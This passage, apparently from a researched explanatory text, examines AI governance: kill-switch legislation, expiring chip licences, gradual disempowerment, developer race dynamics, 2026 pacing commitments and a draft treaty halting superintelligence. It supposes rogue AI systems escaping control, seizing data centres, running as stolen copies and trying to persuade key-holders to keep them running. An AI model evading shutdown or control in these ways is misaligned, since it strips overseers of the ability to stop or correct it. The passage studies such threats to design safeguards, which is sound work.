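A shutdown order works only on a system that somebody still controls, so it would not stop stolen copies or open-weight models that people had already downloaded. The bill would therefore be most useful during the early window that Gruetzemacher describes, and of little use after a system had spread.

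### Chips that need a licence

One proposal for stopping copies of an AI that nobody controls is to make AI chips require a current licence to run at full speed. An authorised body would digitally sign each licence, and when it expired, the chip would slow down or stop until its owner installed a new one. Unlike a kill switch, this would work even if no command could reach the chip. A rogue AI that had taken over a data centre could not simply write its own licence, because the licence would need the authorised body's signature.

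Shorter licences would stop chips sooner, but they would also make a fault at the issuer more disruptive. If licences last 30 days and expire at different times, a chip will run for another 15 days on average after the issuer stops renewing them. With one-day licences, the average falls to 12 hours. If a fault stopped the issuer from working for a day, one-day licences would stop every chip, including those used by hospitals, while 30-day licences would stop only about one in 30.

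Licensing would also take years to have much effect. Chips already in use lack the feature and would keep working until they wore out or their owners replaced them. A skilled owner might tamper with a new chip to get round the limit, and some manufacturers might never adopt the feature. The issuer would also have to know which chips a rogue AI was using, or refuse to renew the licences of everyone who might be affected.

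Governments could misuse both kinds of switch, for example to punish a company or silence its users. In two of RAND's exercises, players discussing shutdown switches in many connected products raised concerns about security and civil rights. Even an order not meant to shut a model down can have that effect. In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the department lifted the restriction later that month.

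The draft bill offers some protection against misuse because the Secretary would have to report each order to Congress and a court could review it. Chip licences could have a stronger safeguard if five independent bodies shared the signing key under the three-of-five scheme described earlier. A government that wanted to stop the chips would then need three of the bodies to refuse to sign, and an AI system that wanted to keep running would have to persuade three to sign.

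## Will people keep the restrictions in place when access is useful?

An AI system doesn't have to break into a network if people give it an account there. Shutdown orders and chip licences are for systems that people want off their machines, but many AI systems now work inside networks because someone finds them useful. Restricting such a system makes it less useful to its owner every day, while the harm the restriction prevents is rare and may fall on somebody else. People will therefore probably keep loosening restrictions unless they stand to lose more than they gain by it, and nothing companies or governments agreed in 2026 ensures that they will.

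### Access that nobody had to steal

An agent that answers email or shops for someone needs access to that person's accounts. Its user gives it the access that an intruder would have to steal, and the more accounts the agent can use, the more useful it is.

This isn't a takeover, because the user can disconnect the agent, and the developer can also switch off the model behind it if that model runs on the developer's servers. But when many agents share a model, one fault in it could affect many people's accounts on the same day.

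Developers also rely heavily on AI to build their own systems. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies, though four years earlier it could hardly produce one sensible line. Some of that code presumably runs the sandboxes and monitors meant to contain newer models. Employees can review it, but a company that went back to writing all its code by hand would soon fall behind its rivals.

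### How control can drain away

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies through this kind of delegation, even without an AI rebellion or a single great advance in AI. According to the paper, governments have to keep people reasonably content because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies have to because they need workers and customers. If AI did most of the work, a government could collect its taxes from AI companies and ignore its citizens with fewer consequences. Citizens could still vote, but they would have less bargaining power.

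Losses in one part of society can also speed up losses in another. A company that no longer needs many workers has more money to lobby for rules that suit it, and the workers it dismissed have less money to oppose those rules. Each decision to use AI may be sensible for whoever makes it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that no single agent or event causes this kind of loss, which means that preventing it would depend largely on the people who decide how society uses AI.

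*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios like this one assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may be wrong, because people who are losing their jobs can still vote for a while, and may vote to interrupt AI development.

People who delegate authority can also limit it, audit it and take it back, as shareholders do with managers. The company with the complaints agent could let it refund up to $50, check 100 of its replies each month against the payment records, and cancel its password if the checks went badly. Such checks are better at catching common faults than rare ones. If one reply in a hundred contained a false promise, a sample of 100 would include at least one about 63% of the time. If one in a thousand did, the sample would include one about 10% of the time.

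Taking authority back gets harder over time. Suppose the agent sends 10,000 replies a month and a person can write 500. In the first year, the company still employs the 20 people who used to do the work, so it can suspend the agent whenever it likes. Two years later, only the clerk is left. If the company suspends the agent then and needs three months to hire and train replacements, about 28,500 customers will be waiting for replies by the end. The company still has the authority to suspend the agent, but doing so would delay so many replies that managers may put up with quite serious faults instead.

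The company could avoid this by keeping four more people in practice, who could answer the 2,000 most urgent complaints each month in an emergency. But it would have to pay them every month for an emergency that might never come, and a competitor without them could charge less. So the reply to Kulveit and colleagues is right about what people can do, but competition makes them less likely to do it.

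### Two developers and one temptation

AI developers face the same problem with higher stakes. Suppose developers A and B must each choose whether to keep a restriction that slows their work, such as testing new agents only behind an air gap, or loosen it. The numbers below are invented, and higher numbers are better for the developer.

| | B restricts | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
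| A loosens | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B restricts, A can get 4 instead of 3 by loosening, and if B loosens, A can get 2 instead of 1 by loosening too. A does better by loosening whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both loosen and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both restricted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter by employees of the leading developers, similarly describes each company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The table also leaves out everyone who doesn't work for A or B. If loosening the restrictions endangers the public, both companies can be fairly satisfied with an outcome that is terrible for other people.

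A penalty can change whether a company loosens its restrictions. Let *p* be the chance that someone detects the loosening, and *F* the penalty if they do. Loosening gains a company 1 whatever its rival does, so restricting is better when *p* × *F* is greater than 1. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to be more than 2, and if they catch a tenth, it has to be more than 10.

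Liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, is one source of such a penalty. It works well when victims can trace the harm to a company that can afford to pay for it, but badly for a catastrophe, because no company can pay more than it owns. Verification raises *p* and reassures each company that others are keeping restrictions too. Shared rules can bind both companies on the same day, so neither has to go first.

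Repetition helps too, since developers face this choice again with every new model. If A restricts only as long as B does, B gains 1 by loosening once but loses 1 in every later round, because both then loosen and get 2 instead of 3. Restricting is then worthwhile for B if there is always more than an even chance of another round. But if B thinks the next model will settle the race, it expects no later losses to offset the gain from loosening. A must also be able to see what B did, and developers loosen many of their restrictions where no outsider can see.

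Amodei believes a company can also benefit from caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If such rewards were worth more than 1 in the table, both companies would restrict without any penalty. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which leads others to race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but he thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall.

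### What companies tried in 2026

The employees' letter was an attempt to get shared rules. It had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* on July 28, and later reached 1,386. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not ask for a slowdown, which probably made the letter easier to sign. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who help set the pace of AI development. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, commented that such measures work only internationally, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

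In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But companies give up nothing by endorsing a slower pace until they actually slow down.

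Anthropic did give up development time in November when it postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next models by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, the most advanced ones, until it had better filters against misuse. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work.

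Anthropic's delay of one training run will probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives, because the rest of its research continues. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland considers this a slight underestimate.

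Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable model to help build its successors. This would slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

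| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Lifland's figures in the second row are for 60 to 90 days. Both sets of estimates come from versions of the same model, so they are not independent, and Lifland warns that the uncertainty is high. Both assume that developers repeat the wait as AI improves. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

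In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The comparison is fair if the aim is to postpone superintelligence. Amodei had suggested in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and none of these measures would provide that much time.

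But people can also use a delay to improve security. According to Constantin, Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Six more weeks of such work could make it harder for anyone, including an AI system, to copy the weights, though no one outside the company can say how much harder.

### Audits without penalties

The American government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the accord's four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. On December 3, the companies and the government's AI task force set the first deadlines, which are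 December 31 for hiring outside auditors and dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

Good auditors would make it more likely that someone notices when a company loosens its restrictions. But the Accord is not legally binding and sets no fine, so a higher chance of being caught does not increase the fine a company can expect. A critical audit might still embarrass a company or help someone who sues it, but only if outsiders can read the audit. The companies will also choose their own auditors, who may not want to lose a client.

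In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Amodei now agrees that voluntary action is not enough. In his November essay, he proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The law would let the government block a dangerous model from being released or used inside the company. The day the essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit.

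David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote him arguing that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many businesses that make small custom models cannot. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval.

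Sacks is right that audits and risk assessments can cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. That criticism applies much less to the waiting period, because only a company with a frontier model would have to wait. Lawmakers could also exempt smaller developers, as the AI Kill Switch Act would, but they would then have to accept some risk from small models, especially open-weight ones. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, which seems the better position because courts usually act only after harm has occurred.

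By early December, VandeHei and Allen could not point to any new laws or real enforcement since Amodei's first essay. Even a strict American law would not cover developers abroad, so some researchers want governments to agree on much stronger limits.

### A draft agreement to stop

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes how countries could agree to a halt that might last decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it, belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They therefore want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would bring in nearly every other country, using sanctions where persuasion failed.

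The agreement would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs during it.

| Operations in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10^22 | Allowed |

The upper limit on training compute is low enough that a developer could not repeat the training run of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models, and developers could keep building narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

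To check compliance, the coalition would first have to find the world's AI chips. Intelligence agencies would combine sales records, data on electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers' tips. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 outside a monitored site, and inspectors would initially need physical access to the monitored sites. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the upper limit.

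However, 16 chips are enough to run a one-terabyte model, like the escaped AI in the earlier example, so the agreement would do little against a dangerous system that already existed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling how people run models would require more invasive measures, and say this is a reason to stop before anyone trains such a system.

The most controversial part is a ban on some research. Each year, developers have needed about a third as many operations as the year before to reach the same level of ability. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run small enough to escape monitoring could match one at today's upper limit. Eventually ordinary home computers would be enough, and Scher and colleagues don't want governments to monitor those. So the coalition would ban research that makes general AI more capable, and verify this partly by interviewing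 researchers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

Scher and colleagues describe several ways their plan could fail. A country might refuse to join, or join and run a secret project. Since the chips would still exist, a country that openly broke the agreement might build a superintelligence before others could stop it. Researchers might find a kind of AI that needs far less computing power. Waiting makes several of these problems worse, because chips spread and methods improve. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist, and suggest building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency between governments. Amodei mentions that the White House has moved towards one such step, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which resembles the back channel that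 players in RAND's exercises wanted.

### The case against stopping

An authority strong enough to enforce this agreement could abuse its power. It would know where the world's AI chips were, decide who could use large numbers of them, and monitor thousands of scientists. China's authoritarian government would be one of the two original members of the council in charge. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because if a company built an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might end up controlling it. They propose narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Their comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away or can't be built, the world would have accepted the new powers for little benefit.

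The agreement could also reward cheating. If most countries stopped and one continued in secret, the country that broke its word would have the most advanced AI. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he also considers a pause infeasible. Lifland sees the rivalry with China as a reason to pause. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States should pause AI research to show that it is serious and then try hard to negotiate.

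People would also lose benefits under a halt. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If the AI that the agreement forbids would prevent one death in ten, a 20-year halt would lead to about 120 million deaths that the AI would have prevented. If the halt reduced the chance of human extinction from 10% to 5%, it would save an average of 400 million of the 8 billion people now alive, and many more if future generations count. If it reduced the chance by only one percentage point, it would save an average of 80 million people now alive, fewer than the 120 million who would die because of the halt.

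The disagreement is therefore largely about how much safer a halt would make people. Scher and colleagues expect a halt to greatly reduce risk because they think developers are not on course to solve alignment in time. Amodei thinks developers and governments can make the risks "very small" while development continues, if they make the right choices.
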